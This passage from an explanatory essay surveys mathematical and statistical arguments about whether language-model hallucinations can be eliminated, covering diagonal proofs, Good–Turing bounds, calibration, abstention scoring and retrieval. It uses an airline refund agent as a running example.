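But uncontrolled variation can disrupt the same training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model this way, its scores collapsed partway through because of small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that learned from them. Training went smoothly when the two matched exactly or when a correction accounted for the difference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, after similar changes to another program for running models, two training runs produced identical curves. Developers can therefore remove unwanted numerical variation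 while keeping the random draws.

The original argument holds only for zero error. An agent that samples from its whole vocabulary cannot achieve zero error, because it always has some chance of giving a wrong answer to any request that has one. Sampling does not rule out vanishing error or adequate reliability, since that chance can be as small as the model's scores allow. Turning sampling off makes zero error possible in principle, but the agent's most probable output would then have to be correct on every possible input.

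## The proof that every model errs on some inputs

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no model can reach zero error on every possible task, even with sampling turned off. They wanted to know whether developers could ever completely remove hallucinations, a term that usually means plausible but false statements from a language model. Experiments cannot answer that question because nobody can test every input, so the researchers used a mathematical argument.

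### Models and correct answers as functions

The proof depends only on which output a model gives for each input, not on how the model works. Xu and colleagues treat a model as a computable function, which is a fixed procedure that takes any text and returns text after a finite number of steps. The same input always gives the same output.

A second function, the ground truth f, gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every input s. The model learns from examples that pair an input with its correct output, and there is no limit on the number of examples or the training time. If hᵢ is the model after i examples, then by Xu and colleagues' definition the model hallucinates when

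for every i, there is an input s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

To avoid hallucinating in this sense, the model must match the ground truth on every input at some stage of its training, so it hallucinates if there is even one mismatch at each stage.

### The diagonal construction

The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models each answer three questions about how many dollars an airline should refund.

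| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **40** | 80 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 50 | **70** | 30 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 80 | **20** |
| Ground truth | 50 | 80 | 30 |

The ground truth for each question is the answer on the diagonal (in bold) plus $10. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, Model 2 on question 2 and Model 3 on question 3. Each model gets the other two questions right.

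The full proof does the same with an endless table. Every question is a finite text, so the columns can list all questions, starting with the shortest. The rows can hold any set of models that a computer program could list one by one, such as all programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, that set includes every current language model. The ground truth for question n differs from model n's answer, so every model in the list is wrong on at least one question. A program can compute this ground truth by running model n on question n and changing the answer.

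More training does not prevent these errors. Let the rows be a single model after training on zero examples, one example, two examples and so on. At each stage, the model has been trained only on the answers to earlier questions, and the construction defines the correct answer to the next question as one that contradicts the model's prediction. The model therefore gets the next question wrong, however long it has been trained.

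Xu and colleagues extended the result, since one wrong answer per model might seem negligible. For question n, the new ground truth differs from the answers of models 1 to n. In the example, it could be $10 more than the highest of those answers, which gives $50, $90 and $40. Model 1 is now wrong on all three questions, Model 2 on questions 2 and 3, and Model 3 on question 3. (Model 3 also happens to get question 2 wrong.) In the endless table, model n is wrong on question n and every question after it, so every model makes infinitely many errors.

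### What the premises assume

The theorem applies to every computer program that always finishes, including ordinary refund software with no AI in it. It does not depend on sampling, so it holds even if chance can be made harmless. But a result this general may reveal little about language models in particular. Even a calculator that always adds correctly counts as making errors under the theorem, because there is a possible ground truth in which 2 + 2 is 5.

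That example shows that whether a model errs depends on the choice of ground truth. Xu and colleagues proved that for each model there is some ground truth on which it errs. They did not prove that every model errs on the actual truth about refunds, or about anything else. If a ground truth is computable, at least one program gets it completely right, namely the program that computes it.

A later theorem removes part of this limitation. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that a single ground truth can make every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. In a talk of the same title, Suzuki explained that programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in one infinite list, but there are too many possible ground truths to list this way. However, such a ground truth cannot be computable, and nobody has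 shown that an airline's refund policy is uncomputable.

Some real questions have uncomputable answers. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the proof that no program can solve it correctly in every case. A program that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong infinitely often, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of corrections and solve the problem. A chatbot that must give a definite answer to every question therefore cannot reach zero error, whether its answers are checked against the real truth or an invented one.

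Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever the ground truth contains a different answer. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues are more lenient, accepting that a model may decline questions and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they maintain that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong under some ground truth. For the refund desk, though, passing a doubtful case to a person can be a success, as it is in Pan and colleagues' account of reliability.

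The requirement of one correct answer per question is less important, because the diagonal argument still works without it. Real questions often have several acceptable answers, so Suzuki and colleagues give each input a set of acceptable outputs. These can include an explanation of why a question has no definite answer. For example, a model could correctly reply that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

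The theorem makes two further assumptions that a working refund agent does not meet. The first is that the model learns about the ground truth only through examples. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about individual models does not cover systems that consult databases or other outside knowledge. A refund agent looks up the booking before it decides, so its answer depends on the facts, and nobody can choose the facts afterwards to contradict it.

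The other assumption is that inputs can be any length. A real model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and in principle a table could hold a correct answer for each. The table would be impractically large, but the diagonal argument does not address that obstacle.

### Whether the theorem explains observed errors

Xu and colleagues also tested five models from the Llama and GPT families between December 2023 and May 2024. One task was to list every string of a given length made from the letters "a" and "b". The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model with the running-time limit described above must fail at some length. Every model had failed by length seven.

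The time limit does not explain why the models failed so early. There are only 128 strings of length seven, or 896 characters in all, and every model could handle at least 4,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the models failed on such short answers.

Another of their tests supports the same point. They proved that some models can learn to return, without error, the character at a given position in a string. Yet all five models failed to return the fifth character of strings with 256 or more characters. These are old models, and newer ones may do much better, but they failed at a task that the theorem does not make impossible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

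### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

A model can err on infinitely many inputs and still have a low failure rate. Suppose half of the requests an airline receives are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on forever. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions. But the later questions together have a probability of (1/2)²⁰, so the model fails on about one request in a million.

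A model can err on infinitely many inputs and still err rarely in use. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The argument does not support that conclusion, because it does not show how often users send the inputs that cause errors.

Suzuki and colleagues built their reply on this difference. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as

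HP(h) = Pr(h(S) is not an acceptable output for S),

where S is an input drawn at random from the mix that the model meets in use. They then proved that there is a training method that can push this probability below any positive level, with as much confidence as developers want, if it has enough good data. The result holds for every possible ground truth, including uncomputable ones, and for every fixed mix of inputs. It is therefore consistent with the diagonal theorem. The trained model still errs on infinitely many inputs in the worst case, but users almost never send them.

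Whether such rare errors matter depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare them to the huge number of possible messages that engineers routinely ignore in data compression because their total probability is tiny.

### The data that the guarantee requires

The guarantee has two demanding conditions. First, the training inputs must be independent draws from the same mix of inputs that the model will receive in use. An airline that trained its agent on requests from quiet months would break this condition when a storm changed the mix. Second, the answers to the training inputs must be acceptable, though Suzuki and colleagues say that occasional bad answers would do no harm if the most frequent answer to each input were acceptable.

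To calculate in advance how much data they need, developers also need to know something about the length of the inputs, such as that at least 99% of messages have fewer than 2,000 characters. Without such a bound, the failure rate still eventually falls below any chosen level, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples that will take.

The program in the proof memorizes every training question with its answer. It repeats the answer if the same question comes up again and otherwise returns a blank. With enough examples, the stored questions include nearly every question that users send.

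The number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose messages use only 27 symbols, the letters and a space, and 99.6% of them have at most ten characters. By the formula in the proof, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ examples. Each additional character multiplies that number by about 27, and real refund requests can be hundreds of characters long.

A better training method would not solve this in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues use a version of the no-free-lunch theorem to show that any method that can assume nothing about the ground truth needs exponentially more data as inputs get longer. They do not think real models need this much data, because language has patterns that a model can learn. A refund policy has patterns too, since two customers who describe the same situation in different words should get the same decision. But a guarantee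 for realistic amounts of data would have to assume such patterns, and Suzuki and colleagues deliberately assumed none.

They conclude that any practical problem with hallucinations must come from the data or the algorithm, including how much computation it needs, and not from the diagonal argument. This convincingly answers the claim that computability sets a minimum failure rate. It is much weaker as a prediction, because developers could run out of suitable data long before the failure rate became acceptable.

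### The argument from the halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of building and using a language model, from collecting training data to checking the finished answer, has some probability of causing hallucination. Much of their argument relies on the halting problem. They start from an earlier result that a language model can simulate any computer program, so no general method can predict whether a model will stop generating text. They infer that a model cannot predict its own output and could therefore produce any text, including false text.

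The first step requires a model that can generate output without limit. Deployed models usually have a maximum output length, so anyone can run such a model to find out whether it stops. The later steps do not follow either. A program that cannot predict its own output may still always be correct, just as a calculator can add correctly without first predicting the sum.

Banerjee and colleagues make a separate argument that no training data can be complete, which depends on a broad definition of hallucination. They consider a model that states that some facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. They also call it a hallucination if it is true, because nothing in the training data can verify it, although most users would not call a true statement an error.

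Suzuki and colleagues regard the halting argument as essentially another diagonal argument and give it the same reply, that errors can exist and still be negligibly rare. Karpowicz makes a different criticism in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). He thinks Banerjee and colleagues' reasoning is mainly about how hard it is to detect hallucinations with limited access to the truth, and less about how a model produces its answers.

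### The argument from competing components

Karpowicz's own theorems concern the way a model combines information from its parts. He describes this as an auction in which components with partial knowledge compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would do four things:

- report what the components know truthfully
- add no confidence beyond what they supply
- give every relevant component a part in the answer
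- produce the best answer that the available knowledge supports

Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the components can do all four when the components conflict over the same fact. The theorem for this idealized auction assumes that knowledge is divided among independent components and relies on a particular way of accounting for what each contributes. He also proves related results, each with its own assumptions, for components that report probabilities and for the transformer, the standard design of language models.

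A small example shows what he means by added confidence. Suppose two components each score "approve" one point higher than "deny". With softmax at a temperature of 1, either component alone would give "approve" a probability of 0.73. If the model adds their scores, the lead is two points and the probability rises to 0.88.

That extra confidence may be justified. If the components have independent evidence, and approval and denial were initially equally likely, 0.88 is the right probability. Karpowicz accepts that a correct answer can have excess confidence in his sense, and that the amount of excess depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts. He also writes that his results are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail".

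In Karpowicz's example of a difficult question, a user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model knows that the talks took place but not how they ended. The model could say exactly that. Karpowicz counts this answer as a compromise because the user may find it unsatisfying, but it contains no false statement, so it would not count against reliability in most uses.

### Which meanings of "eliminated" the theorems affect

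The theorems rule out zero error for a system that must give a definite answer to every question, but not for every narrower system. Xu and colleagues also proved that if a computer program can list a set of computable tasks, some model can learn any task in that set without error from a finite number of examples. A refund policy made up of exact rules could belong to such a set, but one that depends on judgement might not.

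The proof does not rule out adequate reliability in a particular use, because most uses tolerate some failures. Xu and colleagues claim it follows directly from their results that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as databases or human control. That would follow only if those decisions required zero error on every possible input. Even aviation standards set a maximum rate of catastrophic failure instead of requiring none.

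The diagonal argument shows that no model can be adequately reliable on every conceivable task. For any finished model, there is the task of giving a different answer from the one that model gives, and the model fails this task on every input. Engineers could build another model to do it, but the new model would fail the task of differing from its own answers. Nobody has a reason to want such tasks done, so the practical question is whether the uses people actually adopt will keep exposing failures.

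None of these theorems sets a minimum failure rate on a fixed mix of inputs, so they don't rule out error rates that approach zero. Ruling this out would require showing that some probability of error remains whatever developers do, as researchers have tried to show for facts that appear rarely in training data.

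## Rare facts, guessing and abstention

Some facts follow no pattern. A language model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so unless the date appears in its training data or someone supplies it, the model can get it right only by luck. A statistical argument about such facts gives a minimum error rate for some models, which the diagonal argument could not do.

### Estimating how much is missing

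The argument depends on an estimate of how often facts missing from the training data will come up. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next item will be new as the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once.

Suppose a program reads ten statements about birthdays. Four are about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Chloe, Dev and Elif. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement is about someone new is 30%.

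This works because a statement picked at random from the ten is new compared with the other nine only if its subject appears once, which is true of three statements in ten. The next statement from the same source is compared with ten statements instead of nine, so its chance of being new is almost the same. The estimate is rough for ten statements, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of n, whatever the source. The estimate is 30% rather than 60% because the three people who appear once are counted as a share of the ten statements, not of the five people.

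### A minimum error rate for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They considered a base model, which has only been trained to predict a large body of text (pretraining). In their idealized setting, every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes, and the model generates text without a prompt. Bad data or a misleading question therefore cannot explain any errors.

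The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and to calibrated models. Calibration here concerns the probabilities with which a model generates statements, not the confidence it reports to a user. A model is calibrated if, for any given probability, the statements it generates with about that probability make up the same share of real text as of its output.

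Now suppose that 20% of the facts in the training data appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in future text will be new, so roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output has to be statements it has never seen. The model has no basis for telling which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

In the simplest version of the result, with at least 99% probability over training sets,

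hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts seen once and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny, because most kinds of fact have vastly more false versions than true ones and training sets are huge. Birthdays are an exception. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 0.82, and a bound of 0.20 minus 0.82 rules nothing out. A later version of the theorem fixed this.

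Kalai and Vempala note that the bound does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. It also does not explain invented article titles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because a real article's title usually appears in many places, including its authors' web pages. Those errors must have other causes, such as a model too small to store every title, and better designs or training might remove them.

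More data should also help, because the bound applies to one training set and can be lower for a larger one. It depends on the share of statements that appear only once. That share can fall even though, as Kalai and Vempala point out, a constant share of the entities in many collections appear only once, however large the collection grows. For any fixed source, the probability of meeting an unseen fact falls towards zero as the sample grows, which fits Suzuki and colleagues' proof that error can vanish on a fixed mix of inputs. The fall can be very slow, though, and real sources aren't fixed, since new people and events keep adding facts.

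### From rare facts to every kind of error

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to all kinds of errors, and to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". They compared generating a valid output with the simpler task of judging whether a given output is valid.

Their judging test is half valid examples, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half errors, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. If V is the set of valid outputs and E the set of errors, the model's verdict is "valid" whenever it gives the output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

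err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the share of real text those outputs make up.

The proof treats the test's two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose the test accepts 10% of all possible errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them more than 10% of the time in total. They add only five percentage points to err_iiv because errors make up half the test, and this explains the factor of 2. Suppose the test also rejects valid outputs that make up 10% of real text. If δ is zero, the model produces rejected outputs 10% of the time too. Each rejected output has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so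 the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of that 10% must be errors.

A single unknown birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on exactly half the test, so the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

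Kalai and colleagues prove a tighter version of the earlier result for questions about many people's birthdays. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays seen once, a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18% of birthday questions, assuming the questions have the same mix of people as the training data. They also describe a calibrated model that would err on about 20%, so the 18% minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

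The same inequality also applies to errors that a better model can remove. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A high error rate on the "is it valid?" test can therefore come from a poor model as well as from missing facts, but better reasoning cannot make up for missing facts.

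### Why the bound covers only base models

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so they are informative only where miscalibration is small. Pretraining tends to make it small because it rewards the model for giving high probability to real text. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's score. Later stages of training optimize for other objectives. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its success rates closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

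Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It must be badly calibrated in their sense, because real text contains many facts that it will never state. Because such a system can be built, they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which people seldom use directly.

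### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only half as fast because miscalibration also increased, which the bound allows.

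Miao and Kearns then trained four older transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. If miscalibration lowers the floor on hallucination, adding some on purpose might reduce hallucination, so they added it by repeating a few of the training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The error rate on direct questions stayed about level, but it would have kept falling without the repetition.

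In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is probably not a good guide to them. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments do support the main relationship between rare facts and hallucination, although the paper's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem it tested.

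### New statements and false statements

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that produces statements absent from its training data almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates if that data contains only truths.

Their result depends on the ratio of true statements to possible statements outside the data. If that ratio is at most one in a million, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements will mostly produce falsehoods because they far outnumber truths, and a model that concentrates on a few has no way to pick the true ones.

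Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that produces new statements. This is right if the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate, but more data can lower that rate, because a model trained on more facts needs to go beyond them less often.

The most important assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, because a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum that nobody has written down. Refund decisions are more like sums, since the policy and the booking largely determine the answer. Das and Srivastava tested a case with some structure, using simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new text closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be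 a review, not whether it was true, and such simple models learn few patterns.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption to allow for scientific discovery. It adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier makes one discovery per hallucination on average. If each has a 90% chance, it makes nine. In experiments on materials and on gene regulation, models made more discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once. Developers who removed rare facts to reduce hallucination might therefore also lose some discoveries.

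### The conflict between breadth and validity

A cautious model can avoid errors by saying less. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this with a game. An adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates. The adversary then reveals the strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string from the language that has not yet appeared, and nobody tells it whether it was right.

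Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that no algorithm can reliably work out which language the adversary chose, except when the list of candidates is quite restricted. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still reach a point after which it never produces an invalid string, for any list of candidates, even an infinite one.

The algorithm succeeds by being cautious. Suppose one candidate language contains all strings, another contains only strings of even length, and every string revealed so far has had even length. New even-length strings are safe because they are valid in both languages. But if the true language contains all strings, the algorithm is omitting the valid strings of odd length. With only two candidates, an odd-length string would eventually appear and rule out the narrower language, but with infinitely many, the algorithm may have to keep restricting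 itself to narrower parts of the true language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm could avoid this loss of breadth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most lists of candidates none can, at least within a large class of generators that includes models that predict the next token. They required a generator to have no chance of producing an invalid string and some chance of producing every valid string it had not seen. A model could fail this standard of zero error and complete breadth while being wrong only once in a trillion outputs.

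*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) comes closer to ruling out error rates that shrink to zero. It proves that for every rate of hallucination, some collection of languages allows generation at that rate but no lower. The theorem does not show that any real use resembles these collections.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that an algorithm can avoid this conflict and achieve both breadth and validity for any countable list if it also sees examples labelled as invalid. Training after the base stage provides similar examples when people or programs mark a model's answers as wrong. Many uses also need little breadth. A refund desk, for example, has to make one correct decision per request, not identify every acceptable one.

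### Abstention and its cost

A model that lacks a fact can also abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers train and select them on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and no risk of losing one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way.

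They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, at 75% three points and at 90% nine. (The paper gives two points for 75%, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile at anything above 67%.)

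Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests. It has a 99% chance of deciding correctly on each of 600 requests, 85% on each of another 200 and 50% on each of the remaining 200, and it can identify which group each request belongs to.

| Confidence threshold | Decided | Wrong decisions | Passed to staff | Of those, the agent would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 136 | 0 | 0 |
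| 75% | 800 | 36 | 200 | 100 |
| 90% | 600 | 6 | 400 | 270 |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% prevents another 30 wrong decisions, but it also sends staff another 170 requests that the agent would have decided correctly. An agent that always abstains makes no wrong decisions, but it is useless. A claim that abstention has eliminated a reliability gap therefore means little without the agent's coverage, the share of cases it decides.

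The trade-off is this good only because the agent tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, an ability called discrimination. If it were 86% confident in every decision, it would have to pass all 1,000 requests to staff or none. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination was poor in most models on airline tasks.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the trade-off by comparing two models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

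| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model declined half the questions and was still wrong on more than half of those it answered. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, though they might have answered differently if they had been told about a penalty. These figures show how much abstention can change an error rate, but not how often 2026 models hallucinate.

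OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that recognising the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than having the knowledge. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. In the same post, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody could determine the answers to some real questions. A model can avoid errors on those questions by abstaining, but it still can't answer them.

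How to train models to abstain well is less clear. Santosh Vempala told IBM's website Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining. He warned that this might make models worse overall, because researchers do not fully understand why the current method works so well. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's models, expects that some hallucinations will always remain and that developers will need separate checks to catch unsupported statements.

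### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, a model can look up a fact instead of guessing or abstaining. A birthday that appears once in the training data is hard for a model to reproduce from memory but easy to find in a database. Kalai and Vempala note that their analysis supports consulting such a database even if it contains nothing beyond the training data. Once the record is in the model's context, the answer is no longer arbitrary, so the statistical reason for an error disappears.

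They make a similar point about tasks based on a given document, such as summaries. Models do invent details in these tasks, but there is no clear statistical argument that they must, because a program that can check the output against the document can filter out the mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but they do not consider it a complete solution. Training on ordinary tests still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Search also does little to prevent calculation errors, such as miscounting letters.

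The refund agent can look up the most important arbitrary facts, such as the fare and the date of travel, in the airline's booking system, though it can still open the wrong record or misread the right one. Some facts are not in any database the airline can search. If a customer says she missed her flight because her father had died, the agent cannot look up whether this is true, but it can ask for a document or pass the case to staff.

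## Unfamiliar inputs and the widening range of uses

The refund agent can look up a fare, but it cannot look up how to handle a kind of request that nobody foresaw. The argument from breadth holds that some such gap will always remain:

1. People can give a general-purpose AI system an unlimited variety of inputs.
2. Developers can train and test it on only a finite number of them.
3. Success on familiar inputs does not guarantee success on unfamiliar ones.
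4. There will therefore always be some domain in which the system is not reliable enough.

The conclusion denies adequate reliability everywhere. It leaves room for adequate reliability in any one use, such as refunds.

The premises are close to true. A real model's possible inputs are finite, but nobody could test more than a minute fraction of them. However, the conclusion does not follow, because a system may never fail even if testing cannot guarantee that. Checking a calculator on 1,000 sums does not prove that its next answer will be right, yet it may add every pair of numbers correctly. Supporters need a further premise, that unfamiliar domains keep appearing and that systems keep failing in some of them.

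### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 that may offer support. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, summarizes it as showing that no optimization algorithm is better than the others on every kind of problem. An algorithm can do better only if some problems are more likely than others and it suits the likely ones. Under a similar theorem about learning from examples, all learners are equally accurate on inputs they have not seen when accuracy is averaged over every possible ground truth.

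Suppose an agent learns a refund policy from four past cases. The airline denied refunds to customers who cancelled 10 and 20 hours before departure, and approved them for customers who cancelled 30 and 40 hours before. The agent must now decide two new cases, at 15 and 35 hours. A sensible learner infers a cutoff somewhere between 20 and 30 hours, so it denies the first and approves the second. A contrary learner does the opposite. Four policies fit the past cases:

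| Correct decision at 15 hours | Correct decision at 35 hours | Sensible learner gets right | Contrary learner gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Approve | 2 | 0 |
| Deny | Deny | 1 | 1 |
| Approve | Approve | 1 | 1 |
| Approve | Deny | 0 | 2 |

Each learner averages one correct decision out of two, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The four policies are not equally likely, although the average weights them equally. Few airlines would refund a customer who gave 15 hours' notice but refuse one who gave 20. If the policy with a single cutoff has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the sensible learner is right 98% of the time and the contrary learner 2%. Real tasks have this kind of structure, and models can learn it, as they do with addition.

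The theorem therefore shows that a learner must assume something about how new cases resemble old ones, but not that the assumption will be false. Still, an assumption that works in one domain can fail in another. If a partner airline refunds only customers who cancel at least 48 hours ahead, an agent that applies the familiar cutoff will make wrong decisions, because its four examples contain no information about the partner's rule.

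### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu, a computer scientist at Temple University (not the Xu of the diagonal proof), combines this point with the assumption that a language model must work in an open world, where space, time and the range of tasks have no bounds. A language model maps input text to output text. Like any learner, it has to generalize from its examples, and nothing guarantees that future cases will match them. In an open world, he argues, errors of generalization are therefore inevitable.

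He illustrates the problem with Bertrand Russell's turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey at the same time every day, and it concludes that he always will, but one day he slaughters it.

Xu calls a world closed if the patterns in past data continue to hold. He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that enough data can largely remove hallucination in a closed world. Their proof covers only that case, and they also exclude cases where the acceptable answers change over time.

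Xu distinguishes three sources of error:

- The world may change, so that a model names a country's former capital as its present one.
- A model may misremember something in its training data. Developers can correct this, at least in principle, because the data is finite.
- A model may generalize wrongly, by picking one of several patterns that all fit its experience.

Xu counts only misremembering and wrong generalization as hallucination, and considers only wrong generalization inevitable. A model could avoid wrong generalization by replying "I don't know" to everything outside its training data, but he thinks this would make the model no more useful than a database. For example, a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2, and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, should be able to work out 1 × 2.

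Even if success is never assured, failure may not be inevitable, so Xu's argument has the same gap as the argument from breadth. As with random sampling, an error may never occur if its probability falls fast enough from one task to the next, and errors that are certain to occur may still be rare. Xu accepts that hallucinations can be rare or negligible in restricted domains, so his argument applies to zero error and to reliability everywhere, not to adequate reliability in one use.

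His argument about finite inputs also weakens his case. He objects to the diagonal proof on the grounds that real inputs have a limited length, so a training set could in theory contain them all. But a model trained on every possible input would have nothing left to generalize to, so it could not generalize wrongly. Such a model could still give outdated answers after the world changed, but Xu does not count those as hallucinations.

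Xu's argument applies equally to people, as he points out. Airline staff also meet unfamiliar requests and sometimes mishandle them, and airlines tolerate this.

### The arithmetic of "everywhere"

Reliability everywhere is a demanding standard even if every single use is likely to meet its own. Suppose people use a system in 1,000 ways, and each use has a 99% chance of being adequate. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 uses are adequate is

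0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

On average, ten uses would fall short. For an even chance that none did, each use would need a 99.93% chance of being adequate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that uses succeed or fail independently, which is unrealistic when they share a model. A model that gets better at reading long documents could improve at refunds, insurance claims and legal research at once. At the extreme, if all 1,000 uses succeed or fail together, the chance that all are adequate is 99%.

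A less extreme case gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that developers solve some general problem, such as following long instructions. If they do, each use has a 99.99% chance of being adequate; otherwise, the chance is only about 90%. The average for a single use is still about 99%, but the chance that all 1,000 are adequate is about 81%.

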